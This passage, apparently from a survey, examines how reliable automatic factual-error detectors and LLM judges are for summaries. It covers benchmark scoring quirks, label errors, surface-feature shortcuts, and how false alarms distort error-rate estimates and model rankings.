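The fall from 0.835 to 0.323 exaggerates the loss of skill. The scoring appears to give a perfect score for flagging nothing in an error-free summary, and about 70% of the summaries in RAGTruth as a whole have no errors. If the test set is similar, a program that never flagged anything would score about 0.70, well above GPT-5 mini. Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing scores across test sets for similar reasons. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators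 marked characters, words, names or sentences.

Comparisons within a column are safer. On FaithBench, the prompted GPT-5 mini did best, and its results also varied least across the benchmark's six tasks, which include translation and question answering. It entirely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked passages. GPT-5.4 reviewed these misses and judged the human label wrong in 64% of cases, but no human checked its judgements.

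### Newer language models as judges

The newest summaries in SHAM-Bench come from 2024 models, so it doesn't measure how well detectors handle summaries from the leading models of 2026. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on much older summaries of CNN/DM articles from QAGS and SummEval. The models agreed with the human labels on 86% to 88% of the QAGS summaries and 87% to 89% of the SummEval summaries. The SummEval result is less impressive than it looks, because accepting every summary would give 82% agreement.

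Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where a model's answer differed from the label. When both models gave the same answer and the label differed, the reviewers judged the models correct in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS and 55 of 63 from SummEval. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Even so, part of the remaining gap between current models and old labels evidently comes from errors in the labels.

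Smaller judges are less dependable. In *Averaging Bias*, the open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. Such errors add up over a summary. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects 27% of error-free three-sentence summaries.

### Surface features and harmless edits

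A metric can also score well on newer summaries by relying on surface features rather than detecting factual errors. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a classifier on such features, using mainly summaries by older models, and ran it on newer test sets, mostly written by large language models. It judged some summaries correctly and with confidence, so simple features such as word overlap still predict some of the labels. The older metrics, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, did much worse on the remaining summaries.

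Their experiment with edits used faulty summaries that people had corrected with as few changes as possible. GPT-4 also reworded the summaries without changing their meaning. A good metric should raise its score for the correction and leave it almost unchanged for the rewording. QuestEval's scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. With most of the other metrics, adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised the score about as much as correcting the error, or more, even though the error was still there. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits.

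These effects are large enough to distort a comparison of summarisers. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding a stock phrase like "the document discusses" often raised the trained metrics' scores by more than the gap between larger models such as GPT-4 and smaller ones such as Llama-7B. A summariser that habitually writes such phrases could therefore rank above a more accurate one.

GPT-4o-mini has a different weakness: it sometimes relies on facts from its training instead of the document. The researchers gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts, each with one summary that matched the document and one that was true but not supported by it. It scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the document was accurate and the unsupported summary was false. This weakness matters most when sources contain fiction, recent changes or mistakes.

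### Estimating error rates and ranking summarisers

Many people use a metric to estimate how often a summariser makes errors, or to choose between two summarisers. If a share e of the summaries is faulty, and the metric catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share it flags is

q = re + f(1 − e)

Suppose r is 0.7 and f is 0.2. Mistral-7B's true error rate on RAGTruth's news articles was 65%, and the metric would flag 53% of its summaries. GPT-3.5's true rate was 6%, and the metric would flag 23%. The better the summariser, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms, which would be 13% for Mistral-7B and 83% for GPT-3.5.

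The metric can even rank two summarisers in the wrong order, because r and f also depend on how a model writes. Suppose the first model makes errors in 5% of its summaries but rewords heavily, so the metric wrongly flags 30% of its correct summaries. The second makes errors in 15% but mostly copies, so the metric wrongly flags only 10% of its correct summaries. With r still at 0.7, the metric flags 32% of all the first model's summaries and 19% of the second's, so the second looks more accurate.

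*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found such distortions in three versions of MiniCheck and two prompted GPT models, all tested on LLM-AggreFact. All five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72% on TofuEval's interview summaries, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate of the best summariser on that set by 12 points, and one version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference because a checker that misses many errors can score the same as one that raises many false alarms.

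GPT-4 Turbo also gave the wrong result for 26% of pairs of summarisers, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck did so for 20%. In most of these cases, the checker either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they did show. When the labels showed a significant difference, no checker found a significant difference in the opposite direction. However, each dataset contains at most six summarisers and few examples, so small reversals would have been hard to detect.

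The most consistent remedy that Godbole and Jia tested was to tune the threshold on human-labelled examples until the reported error rate matched the true one. For checkers that give only yes-or-no verdicts, a user can instead estimate r and f from labelled examples and solve the equation above for the true rate:

e = (q − f) / (r − f)

Either remedy needs labelled summaries from the model being evaluated, because r, f and the best threshold can all change from one model to another. At GPT-3.5's error rate, 200 labelled summaries would include only about 11 faulty ones, and an estimate of r based on 11 cases could easily be off by 25 points.
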